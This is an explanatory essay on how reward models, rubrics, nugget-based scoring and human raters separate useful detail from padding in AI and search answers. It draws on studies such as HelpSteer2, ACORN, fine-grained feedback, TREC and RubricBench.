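reward = 0.3 × helpfulness + 0.74 × correctness + 0.46 × coherence + 0.47 × complexity − 0.33 × verbosity

Two extra points of verbosity lower an answer's overall score by 0.66. Offsetting that would take an extra 0.9 points of correctness or 2.2 points of helpfulness.

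Whether a useful addition raises the reward therefore depends on which scales raters credit it on. If adding the advice about cold water to "About ten minutes" raises verbosity from 0 to 2 and helpfulness from 3 to 4, the reward falls by 0.36. If raters also thought the short answer was incomplete, and the advice raised correctness from 3 to 4, the reward would rise by 0.38 instead. The guidelines leave raters to decide whether such advice is a necessary detail, so the same sentence could raise or lower the reward.

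NVIDIA chose these weights because they most often picked the better answer on RewardBench, the benchmark it also used in the HelpSteer2-Preference study. They don't estimate how people trade information against length. For example, one more point for complexity adds 0.47 to the reward, more than one more point for helpfulness does, but few people asking how to boil an egg would want more technical language. The split between helpfulness and correctness also means little, because the two scores nearly always move together. One more point on both adds 1.04, enough to offset the penalty for three more points of verbosity.

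The exact weights hardly mattered. Using whole-number weights lowered accuracy on the benchmark by 0.2 points, and using helpfulness alone lowered it by 1.0. The 1.0-point drop probably overstates the benefit of using all five scales, because NVIDIA chose the weights on the same benchmark it used to measure accuracy. In the later HelpSteer2-Preference study, the five scales had no advantage.

When Wang and colleagues later trained language models, they dropped the verbosity penalty. The reward was 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, with no term for length. With one training method, the average answer went from 1,514 characters to 1,497, and its quality score, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 7.96 to 8.13 out of 10. With another, the average went from 1,532 characters to 1,492 and the score from 8.04 to 8.09. The quality gains are small, but they did not come from longer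 answers.

Answers did grow when Wang and colleagues used a single-score reward model trained on both helpfulness ratings and preferences. The average length rose from 1,729 characters to 1,843 with one training method and to 2,200 with another. This supports using separate scales only weakly, because the two studies started from different language models. The second method also raised scores on a test that corrects for length, so some of the extra text was probably useful.

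Developers can avoid fixed weights by telling the model which scores to aim for. In SteerLM, the method for which NVIDIA collected the first dataset, a language model learns from answers labelled with their scores, then writes new ones to match the scores requested. When Wang and colleagues raised the requested verbosity, the average answer grew from 422 characters to 1,125. An executive could ask for a short answer and an engineer for a long one, and no one would have to choose one weight for length that applies to everyone.

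Someone still has to choose which scores to request by default. In 2023 NVIDIA normally requested a 4 on all five scales, including verbosity, although it had built the dataset partly to stop models from favoring length for its own sake. For HelpSteer2, whose answers were about three times as long, Wang and colleagues found that requesting a 2 for verbosity and complexity worked better.

There is some evidence that the separate labels helped. In the first study, Wang and colleagues trained versions of the model that each left out one scale. The full version scored 7.54 out of 10 for quality, again with GPT-4 as the judge. The score fell to 6.92 without correctness and 7.07 without verbosity, and it also fell without each of the other three scales. But the test had only 80 questions, each with one follow-up. Leaving out any scale also made the answers shorter, which may have lowered some of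 GPT-4's scores.

### A separate criterion for unnecessary information

Whole-answer ratings can give padding its own criterion instead of splitting it over three places. Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) did this in *ACORN*. They collected 3,500 short explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and five raters judged each one on eight criteria. The chosen option is the core answer, so the whole explanation is added content with a known purpose, which is to show why that option is right.

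Two of the criteria come close to separating useful additions from padding. For "new information", raters chose none, some, sufficient or ample, depending on how much the explanation added in support of the answer. For "unnecessary information", they marked yes or no for whether the explanation contained any unnecessary statements.

One question asks why a shirt no longer has a hole in it, and the right option is that somebody patched it. The explanation reads "I desire to look good." Raters decided that it had no new information and some unnecessary information. Another question asks why a man has mosquito bites, and the right option is that he went camping in the woods, not that he fell asleep on his couch. The explanation points out that mosquitoes are rare indoors and common in wooded areas. Although it is many times longer than the shirt explanation, raters gave it "ample" for new information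 and "no" for unnecessary information.

The separate criteria also showed what editing had and had not fixed. Brassard and colleagues took explanations from CoS-E, an older collection known for being uninformative, and had GPT-3.5 improve the fluency of some of them without giving it anything that might improve the content. The share that raters considered well written rose from 34% to 72%, but the share with unnecessary information hardly changed, going from 41% to 44%. The average overall rating rose only slightly, from 1.89 to 2.06 out of 5. A developer who saw only the overall ratings could not have known that the writing was much better but the padding was still there.

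Raters found these judgements harder than the overall one. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.442 for new information and 0.433 for unnecessary information, compared with 0.613 for the overall rating. Rare labels can lower chance-corrected agreement, which may partly explain the result for unnecessary information, since only 17% of the explanations contained any by majority vote. Rarity cannot fully explain it, because alpha was 0.655 for whether the explanation was related to the question, even though only 6% failed that test.

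About 700 people took a qualifying test, 201 went on to trial rounds, and Brassard and colleagues picked 28 of them by hand as raters. These raters judged short texts with a known purpose. Raters may well agree less when they have to find padding in several paragraphs and can only guess the user's purpose. The result can't be compared directly with the kappa of 0.548 for verbosity in HelpSteer2, because that is a different coefficient for a different judgement and comes from ratings that NVIDIA had filtered.

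Brassard and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict the overall rating from the other criteria. New information accounted for 58% of the model's predictive power, factual accuracy for 20% and unnecessary information for 9%. Raters seem to have cared much more about new information than about padding. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, since new information had four levels and unnecessary information only two, and models of this kind tend to give more weight to criteria with more levels. Most of the explanations also contained no padding to penalize.

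## The case for judging an answer piece by piece

Brassard and colleagues' raters could say that an explanation contained unnecessary information without identifying the unnecessary statement. Suppose two raters answer the same yes/no question about the five-sentence reply on boiling an egg. One would cut the protein figure, and the other would cut only the repeated boiling time. Both answer "yes", so their ratings agree, and the developer doesn't learn that they objected to different sentences.

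Raters who judge an answer piece by piece have to be more specific. To mark padding, they must point to words that could be cut, rather than rely on a vague feeling that the answer rambles. To tick facts off a list, they only need to check whether each fact is there, however well or badly the answer is written. Both methods should reduce the influence of raters' general impressions, and both let other people check the ratings.

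Raters who mark passages look through the answer for anything wrong or unnecessary, which suits finding padding. Omissions leave no text to mark, so a better way to find them is to check the answer against a list of what a good answer would contain.

### Marking passages

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had raters mark the faults in short answers from a small language model. Many of the questions were ambiguous, such as who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a year in which two people held the office. Raters saw the question, some Wikipedia passages and a reference answer that a person had written. They looked for three types of fault:

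1. words that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent
2. statements that the passages contradicted or did not support
3. information missing from the answer as a whole

For the first two, raters highlighted the shortest span of text that contained the fault. For the third, they pointed to the sentences in the Wikipedia passages that held the missing information. They then corrected the answer.

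Each span could have only one label, and irrelevance took priority over factual errors. A rater who thought the claim about brown eggs was beside the point would label it irrelevant without recording that it was false. This saves raters from checking facts that don't belong in the answer, but it also hides false additions, which can do more harm than true padding. Of the spans raters marked, 76% were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent and 24% were factual errors. The share of factual errors would presumably have been higher if raters had checked everything for accuracy.

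Raters also had to separate padding from useful additions, and they used the reference answer to do so. The instructions said that an ideal answer contains the answer itself and any "crucial auxiliary information", and that auxiliary information was crucial if the reference answer used it. Raters therefore relied on one writer's choices rather than guessing what the asker wanted. For the egg question, a complete reply would need the advice about cold water if the reference answer mentioned it; otherwise, that advice would count as irrelevant.

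Wu and colleagues supplied the reference answers only to make a comparison with other models fair, and they say the method doesn't need them. Without a reference answer, raters would have to go back to guessing the asker's purpose.

The scheme has no label for a useful addition, but leaving one out could count against an answer. Raters found 75% of the answers incomplete. Of the Wikipedia sentences they marked as missing, 31% contained part of the core answer. The other 69% were additions to it, with 42% containing major auxiliary information and 27% containing minor auxiliary information.

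### Who did the marking and how well they agreed

The raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Wu and colleagues reviewed about 70 attempts at a five-question qualifying test, chose 15 people, and checked their work throughout the project. Raters spent about six minutes on each question and earned about $1.65 for it, or $16.50 an hour.

The same people also gave overall preferences, again in about six minutes per question. In that time, a rater either marked and corrected one answer or compared four answers with one another. Marking therefore took much longer per answer, although Wu and colleagues conclude that it takes no longer than comparing.

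Two raters marked each of 300 answers. They rarely highlighted exactly the same words, so the researchers compared larger pieces of text. The raters agreed on whether a clause (the text between one comma, semicolon or full stop and the next) was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent for 83% of clauses. They agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual error for 92% of sentences, and on whether the answer was complete for 85% of answers.

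None of these figures corrects for chance, but the paper gives enough counts for a rough estimate. In the training data, 48% of clauses had a fault of the first type. Two raters who each marked 48% of clauses at random would agree about half the time, so 83% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.66. The same calculation for judgements of completeness, where 75% of answers were incomplete, gives about 0.60. Both estimates assume that the 300 answers resembled the rest. They are respectable for judgements of padding, though the answers were only a few sentences long and the raters had a reference answer to consult.

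### From marks to rewards

The researchers used the marks to train three reward models, one for each type of fault. The first gives every clause +1 if it looks clean and −1 if it looks irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. The second does the same for the accuracy of every sentence. The third gives the whole answer a score for completeness. Leaving aside a penalty that keeps the language model from drifting too far from its original way of writing, the total is

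reward = 0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × accuracy + 0.3 × completeness

where relevance is the sum of the scores for all the clauses and accuracy is the sum for all the sentences.

Since the scores are added together, a true and useful sentence with one clause earns 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, plus anything it adds to completeness. Useful additions therefore earn credit, even though raters never label them. Unfortunately, true padding can earn credit too. A one-clause sentence that is accurate but irrelevant loses 0.3 for relevance and gains 0.5 for accuracy, a net gain of 0.2. Padding with two clauses lowers the total by 0.1.

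Wu and colleagues changed how much the model wrote by varying the weight on relevance and keeping the other two weights fixed, as the table shows. The reward models, not people, made the judgements in the last three rows.

| Weight on relevance | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (first column = 100) | 100 | 132 | 146 |
| Clauses that are relevant, new and coherent | 64% | 51% | 43% |
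| Sentences without factual errors | 76% | 82% | 86% |
| Completeness score | −0.23 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

Giving relevance a higher weight removed padding, but also some of the information that made answers complete. The shorter answers were also less accurate, apparently because the model copied less from the Wikipedia passages. Without the relevance reward, answers were 76% longer than with all three rewards. When asked what it cost to raise the Costa Concordia, a cruise ship that ran aground in 2012, the model trained without that reward described the salvage operation and gave the same $2 billion figure twice.

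Raters can mark which passages are padding, but the developer still has to decide how much extra reading a detail is worth and how heavily to penalize padding, much as NVIDIA did with its weight for verbosity.

The marks did have one clear advantage over overall preferences. Training on preferences lowered the share of clean clauses from 51% to 48%, and human raters found more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text than before. Training on marks left the share at 51%, so it prevented the increase in padding but did not reduce the existing padding.

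Raters compared the two models' answers to 200 questions, judging each answer as a whole. They preferred the model trained on marks for 61 questions, preferred the other model for 49 and called 90 a tie. A gap of 12 could easily be chance, but it is still a decent result for training on marks, because the other model had been trained on this kind of overall preference.

The relevance model classified 70% of clauses correctly, compared with about half for guessing. All 20 of the mistakes that Wu and colleagues examined involved auxiliary information. In some cases the model marked useful background as irrelevant, and in others it marked background as relevant when the raters had rejected it. It rarely marked a direct answer as irrelevant.

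### Where the core answer stops

People have trouble with the same boundary. In *How Do We Answer Complex Questions*, Xu, Li and Choi (2022) asked raters to label sentences by which of six roles they played in an answer, without judging how well they played it. A sentence could summarise the answer, explain or elaborate on it, give an example, add auxiliary information, announce how the answer is organised, or do something else, such as comment on the question. Auxiliary information is related to the topic but goes beyond what the asker wanted to know, and removing it leaves the answer intact.

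The raters labelled about 3,900 sentences in 640 answers, which came from Reddit, the people who wrote model answers for WebGPT, and Wikipedia paragraphs. In each group, between 37% and 44% of the sentences did something other than answer the question. Auxiliary information made up 18% of the sentences from Reddit, 26% of those for WebGPT and 39% of those from the Wikipedia paragraphs, which were not written to answer the question. Auxiliary information became more common towards the end of an answer.

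Xu and colleagues had planned to hire online workers for the whole job, but a trial showed that assigning roles to sentences was too hard for them. Six linguistics undergraduates did it instead, with three labelling each sentence. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.44 before they settled their differences. When one student labelled a sentence as elaborating on the answer, another chose the same label about 40% of the time, "summary" about 30% and "auxiliary information" about 20%. The researchers attributed this to how subjective it is to decide what a complicated question needs. The students agreed even less about answers from a language model, but that model dates from 2021 and wrote far less clearly than current ones.

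Role labels can't identify padding by themselves. In the egg reply, the advice about cold water and the protein figure would both be auxiliary information, though a cook wants only the advice. The closing sentence would probably count as a summary because it gives the boiling time, but the label wouldn't show that it repeats the first sentence. The labels can still narrow the search, since a rater could check whether each auxiliary sentence helps.

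Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) had three experts in each of seven fields, from physics to law, highlight faults in longer answers and explain each one in writing. The study used 698 questions from Reddit, with the most popular human answer and a GPT-4 answer to each. The experts marked factual errors, irrelevant passages and gaps, as well as unhelpful examples, analogies and links. One answer about internet speeds compared extra data to the weight of an envelope in the post, and an expert wrote that the analogy gave no idea what the writer meant.

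The experts rated both the human answers and GPT-4's well for relevance and accuracy, but lower for completeness and for the quality of their examples and links. They evidently objected more to missing or badly illustrated content than to off-topic content. The study's Krippendorff's alpha of 0.36 measures how far the experts agreed on which answer they preferred overall, so it doesn't show whether two experts would highlight the same passage. Neither study shows that raters are more consistent when they judge sentences than when they score whole answers. Showing that would require a randomised comparison of the two methods.

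### Listing the facts

Information retrieval researchers were scoring answers against lists of facts long before chatbots. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test their search systems on the same tasks. In 2003, TREC included definition questions, such as "Who is Colin Powell?", which systems answered with fragments of news articles. The raters, whom TREC calls assessors, first made a list of nuggets for each question. A nugget is a fact specific enough that an assessor can judge whether an answer contains it.

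Assessors then marked each nugget as "vital", meaning that a good answer must include it, or "okay", meaning that it is worth including but not essential. For a question about AARP, an American organisation for older people, the fact that it has more than 30 million members was vital, and the fact that volunteers do most of its work was okay. For the egg question, the boiling time would be vital and the cold water okay. An assessor would leave the protein figure off the list unless they were thinking of athletes.

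A pilot study described in Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* allows a rare direct comparison between this method and whole-answer ratings. Two assessors separately judged eight systems' answers to 25 questions. They first gave every answer two scores from 0 to 10, one for content and one for organisation, which included having little or no irrelevant information. Then each assessor made a list of nuggets and looked for them in the same answers.

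The two assessors ranked 4 of the 28 pairs of systems in opposite orders when they used whole-answer scores, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.71. When they used nuggets, they disagreed on only one pair, whose scores were almost equal, and tau was 0.93. Much of the disagreement in the whole-answer scores came from the organisation score, which assessors interpreted differently. The comparison covered only eight systems, and the assessors had already read the answers once before they looked for nuggets. Still, the results fit the idea that lists leave less to a rater's general impression.

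Lists are less helpful with padding. Ideally, an assessor would count all the facts in an answer and work out what share of them were on the list. NIST tried this before the pilot and gave up, because assessors found it too difficult to list every fact in an answer. It is unclear, for instance, how many facts there are in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". TREC therefore used length as a substitute. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, give the official formula:

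recall = vital nuggets found / vital nuggets on the list

allowance = 100 × (vital nuggets found + okay nuggets found)

precision = 1 if the answer is shorter than the allowance, otherwise 1 − (length − allowance) / length

F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Length is the number of characters, not counting spaces. The final score, F, combines recall and precision, and β (beta) sets how much more weight recall gets than precision. In 2003, TREC set β to 5.

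An okay nugget does not add to recall. It only raises the answer's length allowance by 100 characters, so it doesn't change the score of an answer already within its allowance. The increase is the same however briefly the answer states the fact, so an okay nugget stated in 40 characters leaves room for 60 characters of padding without a penalty.

### What β does to padding

Suppose an answer contains three of the five vital nuggets and two okay ones, and is 700 characters long. Its recall is 3/5, or 0.6. Its allowance for the five nuggets it contains is 500 characters, which it exceeds by 200, so its precision is 1 − 200/700, or 0.714. With β set to 5, F is 0.604.

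The writer could now cut the 200 surplus characters, or keep them and use another 100 to add a fourth vital nugget. The table shows the results for three values of β.

| Answer | β = 5 | β = 3 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 700 characters | 0.604 | 0.610 | 0.652 |
| Without the surplus, 500 characters | 0.609 | 0.625 | 0.750 |
| With a fourth vital nugget, 800 characters | 0.798 | 0.795 | 0.774 |

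How much padding affects the score depends on β. At β = 5, removing all the padding raises the score by less than 0.006, while adding the nugget raises it by 0.19. At β = 1, the two changes raise the score by nearly the same amount. An answer with four vital nuggets and two okay ones could run to about 7,100 characters at β = 5 before its score fell to that of the original, but only to about 1,100 at β = 1.

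Voorhees called the value of 5 arbitrary, though it reflected the first round's emphasis on content and the fact that length is a crude measure of precision. The winning system in the pilot wrote 936 characters on average. When Voorhees recalculated the scores to give precision more weight, a system that averaged 165 characters moved from fourth place to first.

The scoring formula in the 2003 TREC competition favoured recall, which a system could exploit by giving long answers. *TREC2003 QA at BBN*, by Xu, Licuanan and Weischedel, describes a simple baseline from the research company BBN. It collected sentences that mentioned the subject of the question, skipped those that mostly repeated earlier words, and stopped only when it ran out of sentences or passed 4,000 characters. BBN set the limit that high because of the formula. The baseline scored 0.49, better than every entry from any other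 group, while BBN's best entry used far more elaborate methods and scored 0.555.

BBN suggested that either the whole field was still immature or the long answers had "fooled" the formula. Another of its calculations gives the second explanation some support. Perfect precision on every question would have raised the score of BBN's best entry only to 0.614, while perfect recall would have raised it to 0.797.

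TREC lowered β to 3 the next year, which makes the penalty for padding larger but, as the table shows, still small. Measurement error was also a problem. Voorhees reports in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* that two systems' scores in the 2003 task had to differ by 0.1 for 95% confidence that the difference was real, and few did. Cutting the padding from the answer above raises its score at β = 5 by much less than 0.1, so a system that made the same gain on every answer would have improved far too little for the difference to be detected.

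### Who decides what is vital

The split into vital and okay nuggets was a matter of opinion, and it strongly affected scores. An answer with no vital nuggets had zero recall and scored zero, even if it included every okay nugget. For a question about the F16 fighter plane, the only vital nugget was that the first ones were built in 1974, so a system that missed the date scored zero regardless of what else it included. In 2004, the median score was zero on 41 of the 64 questions.

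Lin and Demner-Fushman asked nine more people to label the nuggets from three years of TREC as vital or okay. The system rankings changed somewhat depending on whose labels they used. The average Kendall's tau between the official ranking and a ranking based on one of the nine people's labels ranged from 0.88 to 0.92 across the three years. Lin and Demner-Fushman argued that NIST's assessors had no better claim to be right than the other nine.

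They weighted each nugget by the number of people who called it vital, divided by the highest number that any nugget for that question received. Recall is the total weight of the nuggets found, divided by the total weight of all the nuggets on the list. Suppose a list has two nuggets, and ten assessors call the boiling time vital while three call the cold water vital. The weights are then 1 and 0.3. An answer with only the time has a recall of 1/1.3, or 0.77, and one with both has a recall of 1.

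Unlike the original formula, this gives useful additions credit in proportion to how many people consider them important. The rankings also came closer to each assessor's own, with an average tau between 0.93 and 0.94. Most of that gain came from adding a second assessor, and using more than two made no significant difference.

But votes measure what most people want. If one asker in ten is counting protein, the protein figure will get little or no weight, even though that person needs it. The length penalty also stays the same, so the new weights don't change how padding is scored.

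### Checklists since 2025

Evaluators of current chatbots have revived and broadened the list. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) survey rubrics, or lists of scoring criteria, and call the most detailed kind atomic. Each item in an atomic rubric is a yes/no question, so a rater decides whether an answer does something, not how well. Raters use a nugget only to check whether a fact is present, but they can also use a rubric item to check whether an answer warns of a danger, admits uncertainty or avoids a particular mistake.

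One example is *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), for which physicians wrote criteria for answers to health questions. An answer gains points for doing things a good answer should do and loses points for doing things it should not.

Negative points let a rubric penalize surplus content directly, instead of using length as a proxy. A rubric for the egg question might give 5 points for the right boiling time and 2 for the advice about cold water, and subtract 3 for saying that brown eggs need longer and 1 for repeating the time. The five-sentence reply would then score 3 out of a possible 7. The protein figure would not lower the score, because nobody thought to write a criterion about protein. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer needs, but not every irrelevant thing a model might say. A general item such as "contains irrelevant information" would catch the protein figure,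 but raters would then have to judge the whole answer again, which the list was supposed to avoid.

The result also depends heavily on who writes the criteria. For *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote yes/no criteria for 1,147 pairs of answers, usually four to six per pair. They saw only the user's request, so the answers could not influence the criteria. Two people worked separately on the criteria for each pair, and a senior reviewer merged the results. The researchers had picked pairs that were hard to judge, including some in which the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long as the better one, had neater formatting or had a more confident tone.

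Two human raters then judged 100 of these pairs. They picked the better answer 92% of the time with the experts' criteria, but only 61% of the time with criteria that Google's Gemini model had generated. Guessing would give 50%. Gemini's own accuracy as a judge fell similarly, from 83% to 54%.

The gap is far too large to be due to chance, and it shows that a poor list of criteria can mislead even competent raters. It doesn't show that a good list is better than none, because nobody judged the pairs without one. The raters were also choosing between answers, not looking for padding, although a rater who always preferred the longer answer would have chosen wrongly in many of the pairs.

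Some of the generated criteria would have rewarded padding. Across five methods of generating rubrics, between 54% and 76% of the items matched nothing in the experts' lists, and three of the methods averaged more than 13 items per request. With each unnecessary item, an answer gets credit for including something the user did not need. One user asked about the savings on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The experts' criteria called for an answer that asked for the rate, while the generated criteria rewarded one that assumed 3% and did the calculation.

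Even with good criteria, two answers can tie. In one pair about drinking enough water, both answers met every item on the experts' list. The language model judging them then chose one because it fitted "healthy hydration practices" slightly better, a criterion that was not on the list. If one answer had been twice as long, a human rater would have had no reason from the list to prefer the shorter one.

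## Who should rate and how raters are trained

When two answers both meet every item on a checklist, the choice between them depends on who is rating and what that person has learned to look for. A careful project screens applicants, gives them written guidelines with graded examples, runs trial rounds, discusses disagreements, hides check items among the real answers, and removes unreliable raters. Few projects take all six steps. The steps work well against carelessness, but less well when careful raters disagree about how much detail is enough.

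### Screening

Screening shows whether applicants know the language and the subject and can follow instructions. It can be strict. Brassard and colleagues, for example, turned away most of the people who took their test.

A test can easily show whether an applicant notices that the egg reply gives the boiling time twice. Useful additions are harder to test, because somebody has to decide the right answer. Suppose half of all careful readers think the advice about cold water belongs in the reply and the other half would cut it. Two readers picked at random would agree about that sentence half the time. If the test accepts only "useful", everyone who would cut the advice fails, and the remaining raters all agree, so their ratings no longer reflect the disagreement among readers.

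### Guidelines and graded examples

Written guidelines can settle some of these questions in advance for raters who follow them. The non-profit LAION ran Open Assistant, a volunteer project to collect conversations for training a free chatbot. In its *Guidelines*, LAION told volunteers to put accuracy and helpfulness first when they ranked replies, and not to rank by length. Volunteers were to penalize a reply if superfluous details made up a large part of it and obscured the information the user wanted.

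That rule catches only heavy padding. The egg reply gives the boiling time in its first sentence, so the protein figure and the repetition don't obscure it, and a volunteer who followed the rule would accept them. Volunteers who wrote replies were given a looser instruction. They were told to be concise but include "further details that relate to and expand upon the user's request", and the protein figure arguably fits that description.

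Google has a much longer manual for the people who rate its search results. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 16,000 raters work for Google through outside companies and must read the manual and pass a test on it. The September 2025 edition, still current in October 2026, has 182 pages. It mostly covers web pages rather than chatbot answers, but it defines padding more carefully than most instructions for rating chatbots do. Marie Haynes, a search consultant, listed "filler content" among Google's January 2025 additions to the manual.

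Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) define filler as "low-effort content" that gives readers little of value and does not directly serve the page's purpose. They distinguish it from content that supports that purpose indirectly, which can be valuable if it appears lower down. This is close to the distinction between padding and useful additions. Under the guidelines, raters should give a page a Low rating, the second worst of five, if it has a lot of unhelpful filler or if prominent filler makes the helpful content hard to find.

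The graded examples show how to apply the rule. One is a page titled "How many centimeters are in a meter?" on which the answer is hard to find among off-topic text. Another has a recipe for a drink called Butterbeer. The ingredients are near the top, but readers have to scroll past photos and reviews of unrelated food to reach the recipe. Google notes that the page might deserve a higher rating if the recipe were easy to find and had less filler around it.

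Google and LAION both ask raters whether the extra material gets in the reader's way. This is a narrower question than whether the reader would miss the material if it were cut, so raters could agree well in their answers and still leave most light padding unrecorded. A project that aims to assess single sentences needs borderline examples, such as the egg reply with the protein figure labelled as padding for a cook and as useful for an athlete.

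Training raters with good examples doesn't fix a badly designed scale. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) had people rate answers for correctness and "informativeness", which meant having enough relevant information, no missing details and no excessive redundancy. An answer can score low on informativeness because it is too brief or because it is padded, and however well the raters understand the scale, a reader can't tell which from the score.

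### Trial rounds and discussion

In a trial round, raters practise on answers that the researchers have already labelled. For *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) hired ten people who had a background in the relevant subject or had taken courses in it. Each person had to match the existing labels on 90% of 35 trial records before starting work.

The raters then compared pairs of answers with a reference answer. They picked out the key information in the reference, looked for it in both answers, and chose the answer that contained more of it or declared a tie. A padded answer and a concise one that covered the same points would presumably tie, so the trial trained people to ignore padding. Two raters judged each pair, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.65. Three people with doctorates later followed the same instructions and matched the final labels on 83.3% of the English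 comparisons and 76.5% of the Chinese ones. Both figures are below the 90% that the original raters had needed in the trial.

Some weaker raters will also pass a trial of 35 records. Someone who would match the labels 80% of the time in the long run has about a 6% chance of matching at least 32 of the 35. If that person can retake the trial with new records, the chance of passing at least once in five attempts is about 27%.

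It is unclear how much trial rounds improve agreement about padding. Fan and colleagues report agreement only for raters who had passed the trial. Agreement rose for HelpSteer2, but NVIDIA and its contractor had also clarified the guidelines and discarded ratings. A proper test would randomly assign people to train first or start at once, then have both groups rate the same answers.

Discussion is most useful when raters have understood an instruction differently, because the project team can then rewrite it. Google revises its guidelines when it finds raters struggling with a concept. In 2020, for instance, it added advice on judging whether a dictionary or encyclopedia result would be useful for a given search.

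Raters may also give way in a discussion without having been wrong. Hwang and colleagues showed experts cases where a language model's judgement about irrelevant passages in a research report differed from theirs, along with the model's reasons. The experts could keep their own judgement, switch to the model's, or accept the model's as a reasonable alternative. They kept their own only 15–17% of the time. They switched more often on questions that were only close to their field, and were more likely to call the difference subjective on questions they had written about their own specialities.

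A confident colleague might have the same effect as the model. If researchers calculate agreement only after a discussion, they can't tell whether the raters saw the same padding or were persuaded to agree, so they need to keep the first, independent ratings. If the linguistics students who labelled the roles of sentences had measured agreement only after settling their differences, their kappa would have been close to 1, even though the boundary between an elaboration and auxiliary information would have been no clearer.

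### Hidden checks and removal

Even well-trained raters get tired or hurry, and low pay per item gives them a reason to hurry. Fan and colleagues paid $2 for a question with four to six comparisons, at about seven minutes each, which comes to roughly $3 or $4 an hour.

To check whether raters are still reading, a project can include answers with indisputable faults, such as an answer about eggs with a paragraph about car insurance in the middle. Some check items need to be free of padding, because a rater who ticks "contains padding" every time would otherwise pass. These checks can't identify a careful reader who counts every example in an answer as padding. Using borderline sentences as check items would bring back the problem with screening, since raters would pass by sharing the researchers' taste.

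The same problem arises when a project removes raters who often disagree with the others, as Scale AI did for HelpSteer2. A rater who disagrees about facts is usually wrong, unless they are the only expert in the group, but one who disagrees about padding may just like short answers, as many users do. A fairer way to identify unreliable raters is to show them some of the same answers twice, a few weeks apart, and see who contradicts their earlier ratings, since this test doesn't penalize anyone for their taste.

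LAION told its volunteers to skip a reply if they could not work out whether it was accurate. This avoids blind guesses, but it relies on volunteers recognizing the gaps in their own knowledge. A volunteer who has always believed that brown eggs take longer to cook would see no reason to skip a reply about cooking eggs.

### Experts in seven fields

Raters won't learn medicine or law from guidelines and trial rounds. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 people who already knew biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, technology or history. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in their field and had worked in it.

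The questions came from two Reddit forums, one for simple explanations and one for history. For 75 questions, the experts compared a popular human answer with one from GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. For another 65, they compared a popular human answer with a less popular one. They chose the better answer, noted whether the choice was difficult, and wrote a paragraph justifying it. They spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and earned $3.25 for it. The 260 judgements cost $845 in all.

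Even experts often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history. The other three fields had only one expert each, so agreement couldn't be measured. With 20 questions per field, the differences between these kappas mean little. Xu and colleagues think the experts disagreed because they valued different qualities, not because they made mistakes. They also think that deciding how much each quality should count is highly subjective.

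Xu and colleagues compared 50 written reasons from their experts with 50 from crowd workers, their term for the contractors who had rated WebGPT's answers. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowd workers 20 times. Completeness was decisive 12 times for the experts and 6 times for the crowd workers. The crowd workers were far more likely to base their choice on conciseness or specific details. Ease of understanding was decisive more often than any other factor, and equally often in both groups.

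Subject knowledge helps raters notice what an answer leaves out. One expert compared two answers to the question of why men go bald on top but not at the sides. The expert preferred the one that covered hormones and the environment to the one that gave a single theory, but pointed out that both had left out genetics. A reader who didn't already know about the genetic cause could not have noticed the omission.

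Expertise may not explain all of the difference between the groups, because they judged different questions and answers. The WebGPT raters also had references to check claims against and could skip the written reasons. The experts had to give reasons and wrote about three times as much, so they had more chances to mention accuracy. The gap between 36 and 20 is too large to be due to sampling chance, but the gap between 12 and 6 could easily be.

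The result for conciseness is more persuasive, because the crowd workers cited it even though WebGPT's instructions normally ranked irrelevant material last among the priorities. Xu and colleagues also calculated how often raters preferred the longer answer. The experts did so in 68% of their comparisons. WebGPT's raters did so in 52% of comparisons between a human's answer and a model's, and in 57% of comparisons between two models' answers. This fits the idea that experts care more about completeness, although the longer answers in their set may simply have been better.

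### Who knows what is superfluous

People who favour expert raters argue that only someone who knows the subject can tell necessary detail from padding. Someone who asks how much of a painkiller to take might mark a sentence about alcohol as padding, while a pharmacist might consider it the most important sentence in the answer. On this view, some of what lay raters mark as padding is detail they don't understand.

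The opposing argument is that most answers are for non-experts, who know best which parts they didn't need. A pharmacist doesn't need to be told what a milligram is and might cut an explanation that a customer needed. Experts also disagree about how much to include. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), several experts answered the same questions about research on microbes and cancer. They agreed at least partly in 83.2% of cases. When the researchers examined answers that overlapped less, they found that the experts had focused on different things or gone into different amounts of detail.

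Google uses trained raters to stand in for ordinary people. Raters must know the local language and area, set aside their own preferences, and judge as people there would. But a rater who has studied a 182-page manual is no longer much like an ordinary reader. Even a rater who can judge on behalf of a whole country doesn't know whether a particular person asking about eggs is boiling one for breakfast or counting protein.

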